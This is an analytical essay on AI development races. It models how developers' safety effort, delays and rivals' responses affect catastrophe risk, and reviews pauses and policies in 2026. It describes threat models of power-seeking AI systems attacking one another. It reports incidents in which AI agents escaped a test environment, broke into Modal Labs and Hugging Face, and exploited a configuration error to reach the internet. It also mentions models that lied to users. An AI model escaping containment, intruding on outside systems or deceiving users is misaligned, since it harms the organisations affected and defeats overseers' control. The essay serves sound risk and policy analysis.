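Many models of AI races assume the first-system case. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates an influential model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each firm has a capability that determines how fast it could finish without precautions, and taking precautions reduces its chance of winning. The chance of disaster depends on how safe the winner chose to be. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) divides the race into many rounds and lets the teams decide in each round whether to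 take precautions. The chance of disaster rises with how often the winning team skipped precautions, and isn't affected by how often the losing teams did.

For this to describe the real world, an unsafe first system would have to do its damage before a second one could resist. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worked out when that would happen between two power-seeking AI systems. Let $L$ be the second system's lag behind the first, $A$ the time the first needs to prepare an attack, and $D$ the time the second needs to prepare a defence. The first system wins if

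$$A < L + D.$$

The time the systems take to become dangerous does not affect the chance of a single winner, provided it is the same for both. In one of their examples, the lag is ten times as long as the attack takes to prepare, and the first system is almost certain to end up alone. In another, the attack takes twice as long as the lag and ten times as long as the defence, and the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. If the lag were 3.4 months, like Google's behind GPT-5, and a defence took two weeks, the first system would have to finish its attack in just under four months to end up alone.

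For the first-system case to hold, a *safe* first system must also keep later unsafe ones from doing damage. This is why Yudkowsky argued that a pivotal act was necessary. If an unsafe first system would destroy humanity but a safe one wouldn't stop later unsafe ones from doing so, the every-system case applies, because humanity has to survive each new system.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms over time, using a version of the first-system idea. The danger at any moment depends on how far the more capable firm's technology exceeds a safety threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The trailing firm adds no danger until it takes the lead. On that view, safety effort matters at whichever developer is ahead, which could be several developers in turn, since the lead has changed hands eleven times since March 2023.

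The every-system case is true if attack is much easier than defence. Aaron Scher argues this by comparing AGI projects to draws from an urn of safe and unsafe AI systems, where one bad draw may be enough. Scher gives several reasons why attackers may have the advantage: people die easily and can't be brought back, an AI system might gain control by extorting a small number of them, and some new technologies, such as engineered pandemics, seem to favour attack. Scher doubts that a three-month head start for a safe system over an unsafe one would help much. At a 5% risk per draw, three independent draws carry a total risk of 14% and ten carry 40%.

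Danger can also continue after every developer has reached AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks, and a developer might prevent misuse for years and then fail when the technology or the institutions around it change. Aligning every frontier system would remove only one of these risks. Someone trying to persuade a developer may therefore find a cut from 20% to 10% harder to obtain than it sounds. If half of Alder's risk comes from people misusing an obedient system, even perfect alignment would remove only about the other half.

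The protector case requires that defence is feasible and that a safe system exists in time, with enough resources and permission to act. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AGIs survives, about a tenth will be on humanity's side. They tentatively judge the second outcome safer, but acknowledge that people could become casualties of a long war between AI systems.

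A tenth of the population may not be enough, though. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein refer to a critical mass of aligned systems, a stricter requirement than in the protector case. If at least two of three systems had to be safe, and each had a 20% risk of being unsafe, the total risk would be 10.4% instead of 0.8%. Alder's extra safety effort would then reduce the total risk by 3.2 percentage points instead of 0.4.

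Scher's main doubt about protection is the number of threats. AI systems might compress a hundred years of technological progress into five, and much of that technology could be lethal. The safe systems would have to find a defence against each lethal technology in time, which seems especially hard for biological weapons. Software may be easier to defend, because a defender who finds and repairs nearly all of its own weaknesses leaves an attacker little to exploit. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little in cybersecurity, but that the advantage may shift towards defenders as both invest more. So the same group of developers could be in the protector case for one threat and in the every-system case for another.

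### The cost in speed

Safety effort usually slows a developer down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this loss of speed the "alignment tax," a common term. The loss matters a good deal in the first-system case, because a developer's safety effort counts only if that developer finishes first.

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar are equally likely to be first. Alder's risk is 20% and its rivals' is 30%, so the total risk is 26.7%. Alder cuts its risk to 10%, but it slows down, and its chance of being first falls from one in three to $p$. The total, in percent, becomes

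$$10p + 30(1 - p) = 30 - 20p.$$

The total is below 26.7% only if Alder's chance, $p$, is above one in six. It falls to 23.3% if Alder keeps its full one-in-three chance and to 25% if Alder keeps a one-in-four chance, but it rises to 30% if Alder drops out of contention.

More generally, let $R$ be the rivals' risk, $r_0$ and $r_1$ the careful developer's risk before and after the extra effort, and $p_0$ its original chance of being first. If the developer starts out safer than its rivals, the total risk falls only if

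$$\frac{p}{p_0} > \frac{R - r_0}{R - r_1}.$$

The right-hand side is the share of its original chance of winning that the developer must keep, which is half for Alder. If its rivals had a 50% risk, Alder would have to keep three-quarters, because each race it lost would go to a much more dangerous developer. If its rivals were as risky as Alder was before the safety work, any slowdown would be acceptable. If Alder had been the riskiest of the three, slowing down would lower the total risk even without any safety work.

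The closer Alder's rivals are, the less time it can spend before it loses half its chance of finishing first. With three equal developers in the exponential model, each with a mean of ten years, the expected lead is five years, and Alder could slow down by about three and a half years. If leads have the same kind of distribution but average 3.4 months, Alder could slow down by only about 2.4 months. The condition is harder to meet when rivals are close behind because a given week of extra testing is more likely to let one of them past.

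Under Gan's assumptions about computing power, a developer that would need 18 months at full speed could move about a third of its capability research chips to safety for the whole period before falling 2.4 months behind. Whether this would halve Alder's risk is unknown, but a leading developer seems able to do some extra safety work even when leads are short.

If Alder were certain to be first by exactly two months, any slowdown shorter than that would leave it in first place and reduce the risk from 20% to 10%. A longer slowdown would let a rival finish first, and the risk would rise to 30%. Alder would therefore need to know its lead quite precisely, which is difficult when developers keep their best models private for months.

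These figures apply only to the first-system case, and they leave out the benefit of a later first arrival and any change in the rivals' speed or care. In the every-system case, the order of arrival doesn't matter, so Alder's work lowers the total risk from 60.8% to 55.9% however late it finishes. In the protector case, the total risk falls from 1.8% to 0.9%, as long as Alder's system arrives before an unsafe one has done irreversible damage. A developer that is unsure which case it is in can therefore justify a larger slowdown than the one-in-six condition allows.

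### Safety methods that other developers adopt

So far, Alder's work has made only Alder's system safer, but some safety work produces a method that others can use, such as a better test for deception. The table shows how many percentage points total risk falls if Alder keeps a method to itself and if every developer adopts it. It assumes that the method cuts a developer's risk from 20% to 10% and that the developers are equally likely to be first.

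| Developers | First-system, Alder only | First-system, all adopt | Every-system, Alder only | Every-system, all adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 10 | 6.4 | 21.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 4.1 | 26.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.3 | 24.1 |

In the first-system case, the shared method is worth ten points regardless of the number of developers. In the every-system case, it is worth more than twice as much with ten developers as with one, although the benefit peaks at about six. With ten developers, sharing multiplies the value of Alder's work by ten in the first-system case and by 18 in the every-system case. Having many developers is therefore a reason to ask a developer for safety research it can publish rather than for precautions that protect only its own products.

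The method helps even if only some developers adopt it. In the first-system case, the benefit is ten points multiplied by the adopters' combined chance of being first, so if four of ten equal developers adopt the method, the total falls by four points. Adoption by the leading developers helps most because they are the most likely to be first.

Sharing a safety method also makes it matter less that developing the method slows Alder down. Suppose Alder spends so long on the method that it has no chance of being first, but Birch and Cedar adopt it and cut their risks from 30% to 20%. The total risk still falls from 26.7% to 20%.

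A method that makes AI systems safer may also make them more capable, or at least more useful. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it easier to sell, which pays for more chips. If the whole field adopts such a method, progress may speed up everywhere. At the faster of the two learning rates used earlier, where a month of safety work removes 8% of the remaining hazard, a method that halves a 20% risk would lose its entire benefit if it brought first arrival forward by about nine months. At the slower rate of 1% a month, it would have to bring arrival forward by about six years to lose that benefit. Incident reports and background checks on staff carry little of this danger, but alignment techniques and tests that reveal which new abilities are worth pursuing carry more.

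Rivals also have to be willing to share their safety work. Scher pointed out that sharing a solution to alignment would mean giving competitors valuable intellectual property, and saw little sharing of safety research that was directly useful in products. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would probably promote secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. So one developer's safety work may help the others less as competition intensifies.

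### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether the United States should combine its AGI projects into one or close all but the leader. The effect on total risk would depend on which of these cases applies. If five developers with a 20% risk each became one with the same risk, the total would stay at 20% in the first-system case, fall from 67% to 20% in the every-system case, and rise from 0.03% to 20% in the protector case.

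Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably be worse, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. A single project would reduce racing between American companies, but regulation might do the same, and competition has some good effects on safety. Rivals have reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Forethought considers its conclusion very uncertain and says that its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, below 10%, is lower than many people's. The lower the risk per developer, the less safety improves by having fewer of them. With a 2% risk per developer, going from five developers to one would reduce the total risk by less than eight percentage points in the every-system case, instead of 47.

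Scher objected that the note had overlooked the urn model, in which more projects mean more chances of building an unsafe system, even if they cause no racing. Scher preferred a controlled process that inspects each system carefully, uses the safe ones for alignment research, and builds no more until the odds of the next one being safe have improved. One reply was that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that an unsafe system is less dangerous among powerful safe ones than on its own.

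Scher's preferred process depends on restraint as well as a single project. A single project that trained five independent systems in quick succession would draw from the urn five times, while five companies under a strict common rule might draw less often. Forethought allows for such rules and suggests that developers could be required to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Scher regards regulation that extensive as a form of centralisation.

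In the discussion under *Should there be just one western AGI project*, the forum version of the note, Scher worried that one bad apple would spoil the bunch. One of the note's authors replied that "one good apple saves the bunch" was also plausible, arguing that a single responsible developer could change the outcome for everyone. It might find and share a solution to alignment, or produce strong evidence that ordinary training leads to power-seeking AI. It might also show that careful development can be commercially viable, which would leave its rivals without an excuse.

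Scher estimated that, if achieved, the alignment solution would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk, the evidence 30% and the example of good practice 20%. Even convincing evidence might only persuade the current developers to hold back for one to three years, until many others caught up. Scher was more hopeful about evidence because it would change the views of staff, managers and regulators at every project and let researchers study the problem by experiment. Scher also thought such evidence would be less likely to appear if only one of the top five developers, chosen at random, remained.

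They also disagreed about whether safety attracts customers. The author thought that a developer that could prove its AI was aligned would gain customers, who would benefit from using it. Scher expected fewer than 500 people to be able to check such a proof. The author answered that customers could rely on a regulator or a public testing institute, as people often do with safety claims. Scher later became somewhat more pessimistic, after several companies released models that blatantly lied and customers kept using them.

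The author also expected five projects, two of which have solved alignment, to be safer than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. That is correct in the protector case, because two protectors are certain to exist. In the first-system case, the two situations are equally safe if the five projects are equally likely to be first. In the every-system case, the single project is far safer, because three of the five would still build unsafe systems. The author's expectation therefore depends on the two successful projects sharing their solution or protecting people from the other three.

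The every-system case fits theft well, because a thief needs to succeed at only one developer. Scher supposed that an attacker had a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single central project. If the attacker had to divide its efforts among three separately defended projects, its chance might fall to 33% at each, but its chance of succeeding at least once would be 70%. If one of the three projects then halved its own risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft would fall only to about 63%. Forethought replies that a single project might attract earlier and more serious attacks, and that the government could secure several projects instead of one.

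The author expected the benefit of one good developer to far outweigh the danger from a bad one at current capabilities and for the next few years, but thought this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. If so, a developer's published methods and evidence are most valuable before that point, and the weakest developer's precautions matter more afterwards.

In a later comment, the author guessed that two projects are probably better than either one or six. The simple formulas can produce that ranking. Suppose each project has an independent 20% risk, and the protector case holds whenever the every-system case doesn't. Two projects are then safer than one or six if the every-system case has a probability between about 10% and 50%. In that range, the possible protection from a second project outweighs the danger it adds, but a sixth project adds very little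 protection and still adds its own danger.

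## Whether other developers take the place of the one that delays

The calculations so far have assumed that when Alder holds back, Birch and Cedar keep the same dates, staff and chips. People who oppose asking a single developer to delay often expect rivals to take its place, leaving the world no safer or even less safe. This expectation rests on several separate claims, some much better supported than others.

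### "Someone else will do it anyway"

If Alder doesn't build transformative AI, another developer probably will eventually, but Alder's exit could still delay it. The delay would be at most two months if Birch is two months behind, and up to five years if Birch is five years behind. The objection that someone else will build it anyway therefore holds only to the extent that other developers are close behind.

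Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspected that the objection seems stronger than it is because people who worry about AI tend to treat any pressure that exists as unlimited, and so count a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. She pointed out that even very valuable discoveries can go undeveloped for years. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

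Far more people are trying to build transformative AI than were working on penicillin in the 1930s, so a gap of eleven years is unlikely today. Such a gap may have been more likely a few years ago, when many academics doubted that language models would keep improving as they grew. If OpenAI had not invested heavily in the idea, other developers might have taken years to try it at scale, though nobody can check this. That investment has since produced public results, so if a developer stopped now, its rivals would already know that the approach works.

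Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that only a few months usually separate the American companies and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). His estimates fit the gaps between models released in 2025 and 2026. If the gaps are similar when transformative AI arrives, one American developer's exit would gain a few months at most, and an exit by all of them would gain up to a year. So the objection is a good reason not to expect years from one developer's exit, but it doesn't rule out a gain of months.

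### Staff, customers and computing power

Alder's exit could also speed up its rivals, because they could hire its researchers, win its customers and rent the data centres it had used. Economists use formal models of races to study whether rivals would also choose to work harder.

Other developers could shorten the delay considerably just by taking over the chips of the one that exits. Suppose that Alder, Birch and Cedar have equal computing power, and that Alder would arrive in 18 months and Birch 3.4 months later. Suppose also, as Gan does, that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the pace of research. If Alder exits today and nobody else uses its chips, first arrival is delayed by 3.4 months. If Birch and Cedar each take over half of Alder's present and future chips, Birch arrives after 19 months instead of 21.4, so the exit delays first arrival by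 only one month.

A pause doesn't have this effect if Alder keeps its chips, and neither does shifting resources to safety. Someone who takes the objection seriously should therefore prefer asking for one of these to asking for an exit, or should ask a developer that exits to keep its chips and staff and use them for safety research.

There is some evidence, though thin, that responsible practices help a developer attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and he says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing it a few times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that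 they fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false impression.

The departures that made news in 2026 also count against the objection. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic, some of them because they thought it was pushing the industry towards AI that builds its own successors. Those researchers objected to too much speed. But an engineer who leaves because a developer has become too slow is much less likely to tell a journalist why, so such departures could be common and go unnoticed.

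Customers have no immediate reason to leave during a pause in training, because the developer can keep selling its existing models. They may leave once a rival's models are clearly better, which could happen within weeks because the lead changes so often. Amodei describes the setbacks to Anthropic's launches as "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. However, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a company with a reputation for safety may find it easier to attract customers, partners and staff.

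Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on 30 November 2026, the day it announced a delay, ABC News reports. This is only weak evidence that a developer loses little by delaying, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed rumours that weekend of a breakthrough at Anthropic in breaking encryption, which may be why investors were buying.

### Handing the frontier to less careful developers

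The people most easily persuaded to slow down are those who already worry about the risk. One of the usual objections Grace lists is that criticism therefore mostly discourages the most careful companies, letting reckless ones develop the technology first.

Some advocates of slowing AI accept the objection when a single careful leader slows down now. That would delay the first dangerous systems only slightly, and the leader would lose both its influence over the systems that matter most and its ability to slow development when they are close. These advocates think it would also be a mistake for all the leaders to slow down together today, because the leaders would use up their lead over less careful developers. But they think slowing down together shortly before the first dangerous systems arrive would be very valuable, as would a strong global treaty at any time.

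We can work out when the change of leader outweighs the time gained. Take the first-system case, in which only the first system to arrive matters. If Alder wasn't going to be first, its exit changes nothing, so we need only consider the cases in which it was. Let $L$ be Alder's lead over the runner-up, in months, and let $m$ be the rate at which safety work removes hazard. Let $H_A$ and $H_R$ be the hazards of Alder's system and the runner-up's, if each were to arrive on Alder's date. A risk $r$ corresponds to a hazard of $-\ln(1 - r)$. Alder's exit lowers the risk only if

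$$L > \frac{1}{m}\ln\frac{H_R}{H_A}.$$

The table gives the lead required when Alder's risk is 20%. The inputs are illustrative, with the same two learning rates as before.

| Runner-up's risk | Safety work removes 8% of hazard a month | Safety work removes 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 1.3 months | 11 months |
| 30% | 5.6 months | 3.9 years |
| 40% | 9.9 months | 6.9 years |
| 50% | 14 months | 9.4 years |

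With a lead of 3.4 months, Alder's exit lowers the risk only if the runner-up's risk is below about 26% with fast learning, or 21% with slow learning. The formula leaves out the danger from existing systems during the wait, and it assumes that safety research continues at the same pace without Alder. Dropping either simplification would make the required lead longer. So for short leads the objection to an exit is strong, unless the rivals are almost as careful as the developer that leaves.

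The argument that another developer will take the place of the one that delays is much weaker against a short delay. Suppose Alder leads Birch by 3.4 months, Birch's risk is 30%, and learning is fast. If Alder delays by three months, it still arrives first, and the risk falls from 20% to 16%. If it delays by four months, Birch arrives first, and the risk rises to 24%. A careful leader can therefore safely delay for most of its lead, provided it knows how long that lead is.

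The result also depends on how the risks combine. The objection doesn't apply in the every-system case, because it doesn't matter there which developer comes first. It is stronger in the protector case, because the developer that exits is the one most likely to have been the protector.

A developer that slows down to do safety work may also make its rivals safer. Grace built a simple model to test the intuition that a careful developer should race. In one of her examples, the rival spends nothing on safety, and full safety effort would cut the careful developer's chance of being first from 50% to zero, but half of its safety work would carry over to the rival. The careful developer's best choice is still to put everything into safety, because bringing a rival that is certain to win halfway to full safety is worth more than a 50% chance of winning with no safety work. Grace says her models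 have many flaws. The result depends on the carry-over, which would be much smaller if the rival ignored the work or never saw it.

The objection also assumes that we know which developers are careful, but the incidents of 2026 do not make this clear. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations, mostly during security tests. Nolan reports that in November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer. OpenAI, whose agents caused the best-known incident, paused its training more than once. A developer's willingness to pause may therefore be a poor sign of how much safer its systems are. If the true difference is small, the top row of the table applies, and a month or two of extra time could make up for it.

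### Hardware and methods keep spreading

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that even if all the powerful developers delayed together, they would only postpone the deadline, because chips and methods keep spreading to weaker developers. On this view, there would also be more developers near the frontier at the end of a delay than at the start.

The dates at which developers reached GPT-5's level illustrate his point. Suppose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each reached it a year later, and everyone else had kept their dates. xAI would have been first, 6.4 months after GPT-5's actual release, and seven developers would have followed within six months, compared with the two that actually followed OpenAI. The three leaders would have delayed the first arrival by about half a year, but many more developers would have arrived soon after it, which matters a good deal if every additional system is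 a danger.

When a single developer delays, the number of other developers at a given level on a given date doesn't increase. If Alder delays, Birch and Cedar reach that level when they would have anyway, but Alder loses the months in which it would have been the only one there. That is a serious loss if Alder had planned to use those months to protect the world from later systems. Otherwise, it loses mainly money and prestige.

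Delay can also postpone a danger without removing it, and Yudkowsky's argument shows only that delay doesn't remove it. The date of the first AGI could still change even if somebody will eventually build one and many others will soon follow. If a catastrophe comes in 2034 instead of 2032, everyone alive gains two years of life, and researchers get two more years to look for a way to prevent it. That extra time is worth a lot even to someone who expects the researchers to fail but isn't certain of it.

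One developer can also slow the spread by withholding its findings. Its delay gains nothing directly if it was never going to be first, but its published methods help everyone, including whoever is first. Mertens and colleagues found that shared methods cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 in about two and a half years. As an illustration, if one developer had supplied a fifth of that progress but published nothing, and nobody else had found the same methods, the rest of the field would have ended the period about six months behind on shared methods. In practice, others would have found some of them, so the gap would have been smaller.

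Grace describes a precedent from physics, in which Leo Szilard and others arranged in the 1940s to hold back nuclear research that might have helped Germany. Amodei accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field", although he thinks a leader can also pull the others towards better safety. A leader that releases less gives its rivals less to copy or catch up with. It should still publish its safety methods where it can, since keeping them secret would lose much of the benefit of the extra time.

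### What happened when developers held back in 2026

Several developers held back in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training.

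OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for its actions. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, at about the same time, it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

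Neither company lost its place. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August but didn't take the lead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and two days later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which took first place on Epoch AI's index. Astra held or shared the record for 67 days, longer than the usual seven weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it fixed before it resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Even a very short pause can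 therefore produce useful safety work, at least when the developer already knows what to look for.

During those 11 days, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Both companies would probably have released their models at about the same time if OpenAI had not paused, because they must have done most of the training before the pause began.

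OpenAI may have lost more ground by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns among the company's researchers. Six weeks later, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the record from GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after that. Releasing GPT-6.1 might have kept OpenAI ahead for longer, so this case best fits the objection that other developers take the place of one that delays. But the lead had already changed hands many times when no developer was holding back. GPT-6.1 was also finished, so OpenAI's researchers could keep learning from it in private. The decision may have delayed the public frontier without delaying transformative AI.

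Anthropic, which had just taken the lead, was the next developer to hold back. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

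Anthropic's Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, given how close the companies are. ABC News reports that METR, which tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

The six-week pause at Anthropic probably delays first arrival by much less than six weeks. If Anthropic had a one-in-three chance of being first, for example, a six-week delay in its own arrival would delay expected first arrival by at most two weeks. Its own arrival may also be delayed by less than six weeks, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei expected that research to make up some, but by no means all, of the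 lost time.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours with an essay that echoed Amodei's concerns. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. This is some evidence that restraint at one developer can change what its rivals say in public, but not that they will slow down, because a proposal for common limits requires little of OpenAI until somebody adopts it.

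All of these cases are weak evidence about what a long delay would do. The pauses lasted from 11 days to several weeks, which is shorter than many ordinary gaps between models, so any effect on rivals would be hard to tell from chance. The developers also stopped only some kinds of training or withheld one model, while their other research, sales and chip purchases went on. Staff and customers have little reason to leave a developer during such a short, partial pause.

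Most of the pauses also followed incidents. A developer that has just lost control of its agents may need to stop for its own protection, and the same news may make its rivals more cautious. So if rivals didn't rush ahead during OpenAI's pause, they may have been reacting to the incident rather than to the pause. Anthropic's delay in November is the best test so far because, by Amodei's account, a leading developer chose it freely. But it had only just begun when he announced it. No frontier developer tried an exit in 2026.

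### Company policies on rivals

Some developers' safety frameworks reflect the replacement objection. Williams and colleagues found that 13 organisations had published such frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of the frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Such a clause may let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones.

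The clauses grew broader over time. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that it would then add little to the risk, and promised to press the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, with stricter conditions. It would have to confirm the rival's position rigorously, announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

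The reasoning works best for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get dangerous help from one model, stronger safeguards on a second may not prevent much. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. The reasoning fails for accidents and loss of control. This is the every-system case, where each new risky system adds its own danger, so a rival's carelessness doesn't excuse one's own. If one system has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second like it roughly doubles the total risk.

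A company also has to judge a rival's model and safeguards from outside, and it has trouble judging even its own. If it overestimates the rival's model or overlooks some of the rival's safeguards, it may weaken its own protection for no good reason. If every company measures itself against the others, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

In February 2026, Anthropic went further and rewrote its policy. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), by the news site Semafor, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This rule follows naturally from the first-system case, in which a careful developer should stop only while it can still return in time to be first. But American developers are rarely more than a few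 months apart, so the condition may almost never hold, or hold only for very short pauses. The new rule also doesn't settle what the company will do, since nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model even though its rivals were close behind.

Amodei had by then changed his mind about the value of slowing down. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thought current models were far more useful to study, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He considered the matter urgent because AI was speeding up its own development, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been far more dangerous if they had been more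 capable.

His plan had three steps. The first, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, was the only one he expected Anthropic to take alone. The second was for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He noted that some useful forms of agreement raise legal problems and would need government support. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments, to the extent possible. So the step that Anthropic took by itself slows it little, and the steps that would gain a year or more depend on others.

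Even the first step has been hard to complete. Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment, which OpenAI matched, but says the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, competition can weaken even a voluntary promise that doesn't require a developer to slow down.

Many employees also think one developer can't do much alone. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. Axios reports that the signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and that they believed "intense competitive pressure" prevented any single developer from slowing down by itself. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. A report summarised by Fudan University similarly argues that a developer that stops alone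 falls behind without making the world much safer, so a pause should depend on leading developers in several countries stopping under the same conditions, with checks that they comply.

The signatories' testimony is valuable because they have experienced the pressure first-hand. But the belief that a developer can't hold back alone is also convenient for developers, because it lets them redirect every request to slow down to somebody else. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone for weeks at a time in 2026, and neither dropped out of the leading group. A more accurate claim is that a developer can't hold back alone for long without risking its position.

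Anthropic's rule on waiting periods gives a rough idea of how long one company would wait without a law. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He wanted binding rules because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

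Fear of being replaced is only one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a complete halt. In the November essay, he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he also says that AI has great benefits and that he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. His answer would show whether he opposes a halt mainly because of rivals. If so, a rule that applied to every developer could remove his objection.

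## How rivals change their speed and safety in response

The added benefit of a rule for all developers over restraint by one depends on how rivals respond when only one holds back. If Alder slows down, Birch and Cedar may carry on as before, speed up to take the lead, or slow down because they have less to fear. The pauses of 2026 were too short to show which response is most likely, but formal models can show the conditions under which each would occur. In these models, developers reach an equilibrium, where each does what suits it best given what the others do.

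"Racing" here means going faster than the developers would jointly choose, out of fear of rivals or to gain an advantage over them. A "common rule" means the same binding speed limit for every frontier developer.

### When care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which taking more care slows a developer down, and only the winner's care affects the chance of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* restates this model. The developer with the highest value of skill minus care wins. A developer gets 1 if it wins safely, $1 - e$ if another developer wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, $e$, measures how much a developer minds losing to a rival.

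A simple version shows how the game works. Let care, $s$, run from 0 to 1 and equal the chance that the winner's system is safe. Let each developer's skill be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose that no developer knows even its own skill. With $n$ equal developers, a little more care makes a win safer, which is worth $1/n$ per unit of care because a developer wins one time in $n$. It also lowers the chance of winning by one unit per unit of care, and each lost win costs $es$. The two effects balance when

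$$s = \frac{1}{ne},$$

or at full care if the formula gives more than 1. If each developer knows its own skill $c$ but not its rivals', the equilibrium is instead

$$s = \frac{c}{1 + (n-1)e}.$$

The table gives the chance of disaster in this version. All the figures are illustrations.

| Enmity | Skill unknown, 2 developers | Skill unknown, 5 developers | Own skill known, 2 developers | Own skill known, 5 developers |
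|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 37% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 20% | 47% | 58% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 67% | 83% |

More developers usually make the race more dangerous, and so does enmity. The exception is in the top row, where five developers that know their own skill are safer than two. The best of five is likely to be more skilled than the best of two, so it can take more care and still win. When developers hardly mind losing, this effect outweighs the extra pressure from having more rivals.

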